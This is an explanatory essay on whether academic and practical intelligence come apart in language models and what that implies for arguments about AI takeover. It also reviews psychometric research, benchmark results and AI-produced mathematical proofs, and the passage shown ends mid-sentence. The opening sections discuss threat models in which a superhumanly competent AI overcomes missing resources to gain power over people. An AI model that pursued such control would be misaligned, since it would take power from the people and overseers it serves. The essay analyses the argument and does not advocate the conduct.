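# Book-smart and practical intelligence in language models

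## Two meanings of intelligence in the argument about AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take control of the world from people. Writers who think it could happen usually argue from intelligence. They say that humans dominate other animals because human minds can do more, and that a machine with a better mind than ours might dominate us in roughly the same way. This argument depends largely on what "intelligence" means. In everyday English it often means being good at school subjects, chess and puzzles, but the people who are best at those things don't generally command armies or run governments.

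Critics have used that observation to object that intelligence is overrated, because nerds don't run the world. Politicians, chief executives and pop stars have more influence, and they owe much of their success to charm. On this view, a machine with an enormous gift for mathematics might be a very good employee without gaining power over people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They answer the objection on the book's website, on a page called *Isn't intelligence overrated?* They accept the point about nerds but deny that it affects their argument, because by intelligence they mean what separates humans from mice, which nerds and jocks both have. Charisma, they say, comes from the brain, just as engineering talent does. So an AI in their sense would need more than "artificial book smarts",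 including whatever lets an orator move a crowd to tears as well as whatever put people on the moon.

The two sides mean different things by "intelligence". The critics are belittling book smarts, while the takeover argument is about general competence. Book smarts, or academic ability, is skill at fully stated problems with a known or checkable answer, such as exam questions and proofs. Practical ability is skill at getting things done when the goal is vague and one has to gather information and deal with other people. General competence, the sense Yudkowsky and Soares intend, includes every mental skill that helps achieve goals, including social and practical ones.

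### Where the reply comes from

Yudkowsky has been giving this answer for about twenty years. It goes back to *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks, and most of the wording was already in his draft of August 2006. He complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire executive with an IQ of merely 120. He granted that things other than book smarts help people succeed, such as enthusiasm, social skills, education, musical talent and rationality, but argued that all of these are cognitive. Social skills, he wrote, reside in the brain, "not the liver", and not many chief executives are chimpanzees.

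When psychologists give a group of people many different mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The general factor, or Spearman's *g*, is the single statistical dimension that captures this tendency, and it accounts for more of the differences between test-takers than any other single factor. Yudkowsky accepted the correlations, including the one between test scores and lifetime income. But he argued that because *g* comes from differences *between people*, it cannot measure what all people share and lizards lack. He compared it to measuring differences of a few millimetres in height among giants. Someone who confuses *g* with general competence will hear "superintelligence" and imagine what he called "book-smarts-in-a-box", a machine superb at chess or abstract mathematics but with no special gift for persuasion, predicting how people will behave or long-range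 strategy. In Yudkowsky's view, replacing Einstein with Bismarck, the nineteenth-century statesman, as the model of intelligence does not fix the problem, because the gap between the village idiot and either man is tiny on a scale that starts with the amoeba.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave much the same warning in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the takeover argument to a wide public. He cautioned against picturing a superintelligent machine as a very clever but nerdy human being. He guessed that people pictured it this way because computers were good at calculation and oblivious to social life, and because the people who were good with computers tended to be nerds. He conceded that an early AI might have that lopsided profile for a time, since the skill it would need most is improving AI, which is closely related to mathematics, programming and computer science research.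 But he claimed that a system good enough at improving itself could then build the abilities it lacked, including empathy and political judgement.

This makes Bostrom's position easier to defend than it first looks. He needs book smarts to be a means of getting practical ability, even if the two don't arrive together. He also listed six areas in which great skill would matter strategically (improving AI, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money) and left open whether a machine could excel at some of them for long without being able to acquire the rest.

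The comparison with mice doesn't settle that question either. It shows that in one species, ours, evolution produced a brain capable of both mathematics and oratory. Engineers build AI differently, and the definition of general competence doesn't guarantee that its parts will appear in AI in the same order or proportions as in humans.

### Intelligence as the power to steer

Writers in this tradition treat general competence as wider than anything an IQ test measures, and they define it by results. The older technical name for it is optimisation power, meaning the ability to steer events toward a goal across many settings.

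Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to explain the idea in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page on their website. Suppose you play Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. You can be confident that you will lose without knowing how he will beat you. You will probably still lose if he starts without one of his rooks, because his skill makes up for the missing piece. The number of pieces he could give up while keeping the game roughly even measures the gap in skill between you. A takeover argument also needs skill to make up for missing resources, since an AI would presumably begin with no army and little money.

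They add a stricter notion for very large gaps in ability. One player is "instrumentally efficient" relative to another within a domain if the weaker player cannot predict any of the stronger one's mistakes. You will sometimes correctly spot a blunder by a moderately better chess opponent, but when a move by Carlsen looks bad, you check the board to find out what you missed. Carlsen is not instrumentally efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program that beats him.

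Stockfish also shows why the definition includes the words "across many settings". It steers a chess game better than any human but can steer nothing else. An introductory e-book on AI risk, *Plenty of Room Above Us*, credits humans with "efficient cross-domain optimization", and a chess engine is not cross-domain. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) proposes the name "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. It reserves "superintelligence" for Bostrom's case, a mind far beyond ours in virtually every domain of interest. In an illustrative diagram with twenty domains, the savant beats people on two and the superintelligence on all but three. A machine that beat people on nine or ten would fit neither term very well.

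Some critics think ranking minds is a mistake. Kevin Kelly (2017), a technology writer, says intelligence is usually pictured as a ladder, with lower animals below us and AI about to climb past, and he calls this ladder mythical, like the old ladder of evolution. A related point is that intelligence is really many skills. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to it in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* with the example of two siblings. It may be impossible to say who is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but it is silly to insist that they are equal if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

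That seems right for lopsided cases, but it helps less when both lists are long. Their answer also opens with the factual claim that the many skills overlap substantially, and one can measure how much they overlap in a given kind of mind.

### Language models and the jagged profile

For most of the history of this debate, there was no machine whose intelligence could be measured. That changed with language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a huge body of text, mostly by predicting what comes next, and can produce answers, essays or computer code on request. Developers then train the model further. In one method, reinforcement learning, a model might work through thousands of mathematics problems and learn which approaches lead to the right answer, according to The Indian Express.

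In his July 2024 X post *Jagged Intelligence*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, named a pattern many users of language models had noticed. He wrote that the best models of the day could solve complex mathematics problems yet fail at very simple ones. One model gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and another miscounted the letter "r" in "barrier". Models also failed to recognize whether two circles overlapped, even though they could tell apart thousands of species of dogs and flowers. In his view, people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are, by contrast, highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. He did not think the models' failures were fundamental. He put much of the blame on their poor sense of what they knew, and expected better training to help.

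Garson O'Toole (2026), in a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the adjective "jagged" to a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and others on consultants using AI. The paper described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily and cannot do others that look about as hard. Mollick pointed this out three minutes after Karpathy's post, and Karpathy agreed that he might have seen the phrase before. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy called 2025 the year in which he, and he thought the rest of the industry, began to get an intuitive feel for the "shape" of these models' intelligence.

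A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder. This differs somewhat from the profile of the nerd in the objection, who is strong on academic tasks but weak on practical ones. Comparing two decimals, for example, is a fully stated school exercise with a checkable answer, so a model that fails at it has a gap in its book smarts. A long list of silly mistakes therefore does not establish the split between academic and practical ability that the critics' argument requires.

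Measuring jaggedness requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It also requires a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a method that takes the model's score on each task, subtracts the human average and divides by the human standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely a group's scores spread). The result is how far the model is above or below the human average, in units that are the same for every task. This number is capped, for instance at three in either direction, so that one extremely superhuman skill does not outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped numbers across all the tasks. It is zero for any system that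 is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below.

The worked example compares two Google models on two benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a 2025 mathematics competition for strong school students, 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5). It scored 41% on a set of visual reasoning puzzles, 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. These results give an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved a little at mathematics and a great deal at the puzzles, where it overtook the average person, and the index fell to 0.91.

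Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and they do have an obvious weakness. The mathematics baseline comes from people who enter mathematics competitions, so against ordinary adults the peak would be much taller. Still, the example makes two things clear. Jaggedness can shrink from one model to the next. And it is always relative to us. Morris and colleagues note that no person is equally good at everything either, and they count a model as smooth if its peaks and valleys fall where the human ones do. (This is compatible with Karpathy's contrast. Abilities can rise together without being level.)

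Both of those benchmarks are academic in the sense used here. To measure practical ability, researchers mostly have to run the model as an agent, which means letting it act through tools such as a browser, email or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). The model takes an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action, perhaps hundreds of times. It doesn't have all the relevant facts at the start, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

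### Why language models are a test

Researchers can give a language model an exam and then put the same model to work as an agent. The comparison is harder to interpret in people, because everyone who takes an exam has also spent years running errands and dealing with other people. This makes it difficult to know what their book smarts contributed, and psychologists still disagree about it. Comparing species has the same problem, because humans differ from mice in so many ways at once. Language models, by contrast, acquired high academic ability largely from text, without a childhood.

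Defenders of the takeover argument never claimed that exam results would settle how capable an AI is. Bostrom wrote that if we learned that some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be a collection of special tricks for answering IQ questions. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) that GPT-5, OpenAI's new model that summer, could recite from more textbooks than a child but was probably still less general at reasoning. They suspected that it relied on a vast number of shallow patterns, while a child would use fewer and deeper ones.

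Whether such a gap lasts could affect both the risk of a takeover and how people watch for one. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may lack the breadth to carry out complex plans on its own and would then depend on people to make up for its weaknesses, which arguably makes losing control of it less likely. If practical ability came with book smarts, a model that had overtaken the best mathematicians should soon overtake the best managers and negotiators, and anyone worried about a takeover could monitor exam scores. Otherwise, those scores would predict little about practical ability, and people would have to test directly whether a model can run a project or win people over.

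## Academic and practical intelligence in people

Psychologists were arguing about book smarts and practical ability long before anyone could test a language model. Ulric Neisser, a founder of cognitive psychology, distinguished the two in his 1976 chapter *General, academic, and artificial intelligence*. He argued that academic intelligence, which schools and IQ tests reward, is narrower than the intelligence people use in ordinary life. In the 1980s Robert Sternberg and Richard Wagner, then both at Yale, set out to measure practical intelligence.

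*Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002), a review for the US Army Research Institute, describes how Sternberg's group distinguished academic problems from practical ones. An academic problem has already been formulated by someone else, and there is usually only one way to reach the answer. A practical problem may need formulating before anyone can work on it, and it has several acceptable solutions, each with drawbacks.

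People who are good at academic problems are sometimes bad at practical ones, and vice versa. Hedlund and colleagues cite a study of grocery shoppers who could work out which product was the best value per unit but did less well on a written mathematics test. They also cite a 1980s study by Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker of men who regularly went to a racetrack. Some of the men used complex reasoning to predict the odds, and their skill at it was unrelated to their IQ.

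Ceci and Liker's famous racetrack study is weaker evidence than it looks because it included only 30 men. Hunt (2011) points out in *What Use Is Intelligence* that studies this small can detect only large relationships. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. In a sample of 30, a correlation has to reach about .36 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true correlation were .30, a study of this size would miss it nearly two times in three.

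### Measuring tacit knowledge

Sternberg's group concentrated on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that comes from experience and is seldom written down or taught. Hedlund and colleagues give the example of an Army company commander with a micromanaging boss. One fellow commander constantly took routine matters to the boss and lost his command after 12 months. Another looked for chances to brief the boss and was questioned closely on the details. The commander telling the story took only two problems to the boss, both serious, and handled everything else himself, which no manual had taught him to do.

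To build a test, the researchers collect incidents like this one and turn them into scenarios. In one item from their test for military leaders, you are a company commander whose superior tends to "shoot the messenger", and you want a good professional relationship with him. The item lists eight things you might do, such as talking to him about his behaviour, bringing a solution whenever you bring a problem, or telling him as little as possible. You rate each from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good).

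No single answer is correct. The researchers compare your ratings with a standard, which usually comes from experts. If experienced officers rated "bring a solution" 8 on average, for example, a rating of 7 would be close to the standard and a rating of 3 would be far from it. A high score means that you agree with the experts, so the quality of the test depends on their judgement.

There is something odd about this as a measure of practical ability. Somebody else has formulated the problem, described the superior and thought of the options. By the researchers' own list of differences, the item is already halfway to being an academic problem. An officer could know which response is best and still handle the actual conversation badly. (Tests of this type are called situational judgement tests, and language models have taken them too.)

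Wagner and Sternberg published their first results in 1985. In samples of academic psychologists and business people, tacit-knowledge scores correlated with measures of career success such as salary. They also gave some students a verbal intelligence test and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, which suggested that know-how had little to do with book smarts.

Later studies mostly had similar results. According to Hedlund and colleagues, tacit-knowledge scores had no significant correlation with verbal reasoning among undergraduates, business managers or salespeople. Among Air Force recruits, scores on a tacit-knowledge test for managers had near-zero correlations with scores on four parts of the armed services' aptitude battery, including mathematics. Among Army leaders, the correlations ranged from near zero to .25. Even at .25, one score accounts for only about 6% (.25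 squared) of the variation in the other. In a study of children in rural Kenya, the correlation was negative.

The scores also seemed to help predict performance. Among business executives, tacit knowledge accounted for 32% of the variation in performance on a management simulation beyond what an IQ test explained. Among Army leaders, it added only 4 to 6% to predictions of their effectiveness after accounting for verbal intelligence.

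By 2000, Sternberg and his colleagues were claiming on this basis that general intelligence isn't really general, because it applies largely to academic tasks, and that practical intelligence predicts success at least as well.

### The critics and the problem of range restriction

Linda Gottfredson, an intelligence researcher at the University of Delaware, disputed that claim in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003), writing that the evidence "collapses" under close examination. She accused Sternberg's group of ignoring contradictory research and reporting results selectively. Their case rested on a small number of mostly poorly documented studies in five occupations, and she argued that such studies could not displace the general factor, whatever they found. Sternberg replied in the same issue of the journal *Intelligence*, and Gottfredson responded to his reply.

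Psychologist Russell Warne reexamined the 1985 study in a 2020 book chapter, which the testing site RIOT IQ republished as *Is practical intelligence a real ability separate from general intelligence*. The people who took the verbal test were students at elite colleges who weren't yet working in the careers the tacit-knowledge tests covered. The two groups averaged 45.3 and 46.2 out of 50 on the verbal test. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so there was very little variation in verbal ability for other measures to correlate with.

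Statisticians call this range restriction. When everyone in a sample has similar scores on one test, the correlation between that test and anything else shrinks, even if the two go together strongly in the wider population. Here are eight invented people, ranked on each ability from 1 (worst) to 8 (best):

| Person | Academic rank | Practical rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
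| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 8 |
| G | 7 | 5 |
| H | 8 | 7 |

Across all eight people, the correlation is .76, which is very strong. Suppose a college admits only the top half by academic rank, and a psychologist tests the four people admitted, E, F, G and H. Among those four, the correlation is zero. The psychologist might conclude that academic ability has nothing to do with practical ability, although everyone admitted ranks higher on both than everyone rejected.

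For large groups there is a formula. Let *r* be the correlation in the whole population, and let *u* be the spread of academic scores in the sample divided by their spread in the population. The correlation in the sample is then

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If scores follow a bell curve and the sample is the top tenth academically, *u* is about 0.41. A true correlation of .50 therefore drops to about .23.

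Hedlund and colleagues say that the .25 correlation among Army officers is unsurprising because many of the officers had strong academic records. But if the officers were mostly high achievers, range restriction would lower the correlation, and the figure for the general population could be well above .25. Nobody can calculate it without knowing how select the officers were.

Brody (2003), in another exchange with Sternberg, concedes that corrections for range restriction depend on assumptions that may be wrong. He adds that the uncorrected figures also give a distorted picture, so using them is no safer.

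Estimates of how well general mental ability predicts job performance can depend heavily on statistical corrections. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of studies in 1998 and put the correlation at .51 after corrections. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction, and they lowered the estimate to .31. Mental ability accounts for about a quarter of the differences in how well people do their jobs under the first estimate, and about a tenth under the second.

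Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that general ability matters mainly in school. Gottfredson (1997) argued that general ability is the ability to deal with complexity, and that it matters in practical affairs because jobs and daily life are full of complexity. If so, its advantages should be largest in the most complex work. Grigorenko and colleagues, who are on Sternberg's side of the debate, have accepted part of this argument. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, a study of Yup'ik adolescents in Alaska, they found that everyday knowledge predicted traits the local community valued, but they accepted that conventional tests predict performance to some degree in a variety of situations.

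Hunt thinks the biggest problem in this research, for both camps, is defining success. A supervisor's rating or a salary only roughly measures how well someone gets things done, and a poor measure of performance makes every predictor look worse than it is.

### The general factor in people

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores on a varied set of mental tests.

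Suppose that every pair of tests in a set of ten has a correlation of .40. The best single summary of all ten scores then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.40) / 10, or 46%, of the variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for 10%, which is one test's worth. A share of 40 to 60% on ten tests therefore means that a typical pair has a correlation between .33 and .56.

Warne ran this kind of analysis on data from Sternberg's later projects. The tests were meant to measure academic, creative and practical ability separately, but the analysis often found one general factor and no separate practical one. This is probably the most damaging evidence against the strong form of the theory, because the data came from its supporters.

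A general factor need not correspond to a single thing in the brain. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that one would also appear if the mind had many small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on a large random selection of them. Any two tests would then share some abilities, so their scores would be correlated. A general factor in language models' scores would be ambiguous in the same way.

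The factor is also compatible with some people being strong academically but weak practically. Suppose that academic and practical ability have a correlation of .50 and that both follow a bell curve. People three standard deviations above the mean academically, roughly one in 740, will on average be only one and a half above it practically. About 4% of them will have below-average practical ability. Warne argues that absent-minded professors are memorable because they are surprising, and that such people are bound to exist whenever two abilities are imperfectly correlated. He thinks that personality and motivation explain much of the rest.

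Some of Warne's other arguments are less convincing. He objects that Sternberg's group designs each tacit-knowledge test for a particular job, so the test naturally predicts success in that job better than an IQ test would. This counts against the idea of a single practical intelligence that works everywhere, but it is a much weaker objection to the modest claim that experienced people know useful things that IQ tests don't measure.

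He also makes fun of an item from the Kenyan study, which asks why a baby is crying with a stomach ache. The researchers accepted the evil eye as a correct answer, but they also accepted worms and rotten food, and rejected only mosquito bites. A child could therefore get the mark without believing in the evil eye.

Warne argues that a separate ability useful only in school could not have evolved, because for most of human history there were no schools. This is a reasonable argument about brains, but it may not carry over to language models, which developers can train on exam problems as much as they like.

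In 2006 Anna Cianciolo and colleagues, including Sternberg, defended a milder view of practical intelligence, concluding that it overlaps with general intelligence but is distinct from it. This view seems to fit the evidence better than either of the more extreme positions. It also fits some early results from the University of Michigan's business school, which Hedlund and colleagues describe. Researchers gave MBA students practical problems, and the scores improved predictions of the students' marks on an applied consulting project beyond what the admissions test and undergraduate grades had predicted. The scores also improved predictions of first-year grades, which suggests that practical ability is relevant to academic work.

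The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015), a report on military recruitment, notes that measures of practical intelligence tend not to be useful when they are redundant with cognitive tests. Neisser led an American Psychological Association task force whose 1996 report recognised that conventional testing was by far the most widely used approach in practical settings, but said that other points of view deserved serious consideration.

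### Three senses of coming apart

This dispute is confusing partly because "separate" can mean several things. Sternberg's critics mostly argued about correlations, while the absent-minded professor stereotype describes one person's strengths and weaknesses. Anyone asking whether book smarts and practical ability are separate in AI has to choose between at least three claims.

The simplest is a level gap, in which a system ranks higher against people on academic tasks than on practical ones. A researcher can show this with one model, but needs a human baseline for both sets of tasks, preferably from the same people. A model that beats the average adult at mathematics but loses to professional managers at running a project might have no level gap, because professional managers run projects much better than the average adult.

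Academic and practical intelligence are independent across models if a model's academic scores do not predict its practical scores. To test this, researchers need both kinds of score for many models, ranging from weak to strong. Someone who compares only the five best models of the year will have the same problem as the psychologist who tested only E, F, G and H.

People can have a level gap even when their academic and practical abilities are not independent. For example, Nora might be at the 99th percentile academically and the 70th practically, while Tom is at the 80th academically and the 45th practically. Both have a large level gap, but Nora scores higher than Tom on both measures, so the better exam-taker is also the better organiser. Two people can't establish a correlation, but if a hundred test-takers followed the same pattern, academic scores would predict practical scores very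 well, and all hundred would still have the gap.

People as a whole cannot be better at academic tasks than at practical ones by human standards, because they are their own baseline. If some people rank higher academically than practically, others must do the reverse. Every language model, however, could rank higher academically than practically when compared with people, even if the best model at academic tasks was also the best at practical ones. Models could also match people on average at both kinds of task, with no relation between the two scores.

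The third claim is separate development, meaning that training one ability leaves the other unchanged. Correlations alone can't establish or refute this. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words won't make her feet grow. Similarly, a company with more money might train its models on more mathematics and more office work. Academic and practical scores would then rise together across models even if the mathematics training did nothing to improve the office work.

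There is little evidence that people develop academic and practical intelligence separately. Hedlund and colleagues suggest that the negative correlation in Kenya arose because some communities encourage practical skills at the expense of academic ones. That is plausible, but a single round of testing can't establish the cause. They also describe an experiment in which people prompted to pick out the relevant information, or to combine it using rules of thumb, made the largest gains on a tacit-knowledge test. To show that the two abilities develop separately, an experimenter would also have to give an academic test before and after the training, and compare the results with those of people who had no training. It would be hard to do this over the years in which people acquire most of their abilities, because researchers can't raise the same child in two different ways. A developer can copy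 a language model, train one copy on proofs and the other on office work, and give both copies academic and practical tests.

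## Exams, mathematics and simple everyday questions

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's scores on many exams written for people. The best known was a simulated version of the bar exam, which aspiring American lawyers must pass before they can practise. OpenAI put GPT-4 at around the top 10% of test-takers. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later pointed out that this comparison relied on people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous summer. He estimated that GPT-4 did better than about 62% of first-time candidates and about 48% of those who passed, which made it roughly as good at the exam as an ordinary new lawyer.

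### Harder exams

GPT-4 was much worse at specialist science. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer with a search engine. Each question has four answer options, so guessing earns about 25%. In tests by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored about 76% in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 85% in August 2025. The trade magazine R&D World, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that the best score of 2025 was 93%.

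The human baseline of 81.2% comes from people who had doctorates or were working toward them, each answering questions in their own field. A physicist would do far worse on the chemistry questions, and probably nobody could score 81% on the whole set alone. A model that scores 93% has therefore outperformed something more like a panel of specialists than a single expert.

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, consists of several hundred mathematics problems, the hardest of them at research level. GPT-4o solved essentially none of them in late 2024. GPT-5, which had overtaken the science experts, still solved only 25% in August 2025. When Epoch AI gave 23 of the problems to eight teams of mathematicians and strong students in 2025, the average team solved about a fifth of them in four and a half hours.

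The International Mathematical Olympiad requires full written proofs, which a candidate can't guess. The contestants are the best school students from about a hundred countries. They get six problems, worth seven points each, and nine hours over two days. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal result.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. It also notes that models now take only months to master tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years.

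### Contamination

Language models are trained on a large part of the internet, which may include the exam questions they are tested on, or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination, and it means that a high score may reflect memory more than reasoning. In an essay also called *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on a programming benchmark, but whose scores fell sharply on problems published after its training data ended in 2021. She also points out that exams for people are based on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised thousands of books.

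A model could also learn the usual form of a question without understanding it. Mitchell describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. A model that has learned to use every number in the question might subtract five and get 185. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems with such details.

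These were good objections to many of the results of 2023 and 2024. The GPQA questions have been public since 2023, so contamination could account for some of the later rise. Contamination is a weaker explanation of the Olympiad result, because the organisers set new problems every year, and it can't explain how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before.

### Open problems

In mathematics, an open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered. It has no ordinary human baseline, but there is usually a record of experts who tried and failed to solve it.

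AI began to solve well-known open problems in the spring of 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Noga Alon called it arguably the best-known problem in its field, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. In September, OpenAI's internal model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

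OpenAI released hundreds of results at once on October 6. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that its agents had tried about 4,000 open problems and solved at least 372 of them, or about 9%. The average solution took only as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the solved problems included 90 from a list of the top 500 in mathematics. For most of them, the model received a single prompt with an instruction to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

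One of the October results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

This sum has a finite value only when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of *s*. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, so much of number theory depends on them. In October OpenAI's model proved that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Earlier mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros with real parts closer and closer to 1.

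The full proof came on November 20 from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an internal version of Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day and declared their "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

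International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He said that Claude often "outpaced" him. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

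On December 2 Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a part of a space that an operation never moves anything out of. For example, when you rotate ordinary space around an axis, points on the axis stay on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator (a certain kind of operation) has such a subspace in a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The subspace must be closed, meaning it includes its own limit points, and it can't be just the zero point or the whole space.

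Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such part. The five-page paper builds it as the limit of a sequence of operators on larger and larger finite spaces, joined by very small disturbances. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The site also confirmed that the formal statement was the famous question and not an easier one.

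### Book smarts without the books

A model could still have seen parts of a solution, which is a subtler form of contamination. The critical blog post *Slopocalypse* asks whether OpenAI's model got its October proofs from mathematicians' private work. It also reports that some of those proofs were wrong. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with formal code, and the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew all lacked it. Private drafts might explain some of the results, but it is hard to believe that they contained hundreds of finished proofs that nobody had announced.

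Claude's invariant subspace proof built on earlier work. The idea came from an OpenAI draft that settled a weaker problem, according to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026). Claude read the draft on November 5 and had the proof by November 14. Human mathematicians also build on each other's papers, and this isn't usually called recall. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, found that OpenAI's October result on the Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that people had considered but had never managed to combine.

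People often use "book-smart" to describe someone who has read a lot and can repeat it. This no longer describes the best models. If the term still applies to them, it can only mean that they are good at fully stated problems with checkable answers. That skill can include a great deal of originality, so a takeover sceptic who calls AI "merely book-smart" concedes more in 2026 than in 2023.

OpenAI's 4,000 problems don't test the ability to choose a question worth asking. Other people had stated all of the problems, often decades earlier, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. Many of the mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI in July objected to the idea that AI could "solve" mathematics, because solving open problems is only one of the field's goals. In September, 28 Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that AI companies could shut down lines of research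 without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

The gap between answering questions and doing research is clearer in other sciences. In AI Index results reported by R&D World, the best models outperformed human chemists on average on ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions. But they scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of whole astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, another test of research skills, the best system scored 38.8%, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. These figures date from spring 2026 or earlier, and models from that autumn may well do better.

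After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis had been "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him, but also takes seriously the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend much beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same AI would struggle to plan a wedding.

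### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

Felix Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to the car wash, and 42 advised walking. He then asked each model ten times. Five answered correctly every time, and 33 never did. Nearly all the wrong answers described walking as quick, efficient and good for the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer on its first try, but only because it had reasoned that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution.

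Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and only 71.5% of them said "drive". Seven of the models did better over their ten runs. The people chose between two buttons and had little reason to think hard, so they could probably do better. Still, the result is a good reason to test people as well as models on questions that seem obvious.

The car-wash question has a checkable answer, like an exam question, but it leaves out that the car must come along, so the listener has to work out what the goal requires. Practical problems are often like this, so a mistake on the car-wash question is more relevant to the takeover debate than a mistake about decimals.

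Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied how seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) reached their answers. For each prompt they calculated the score

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

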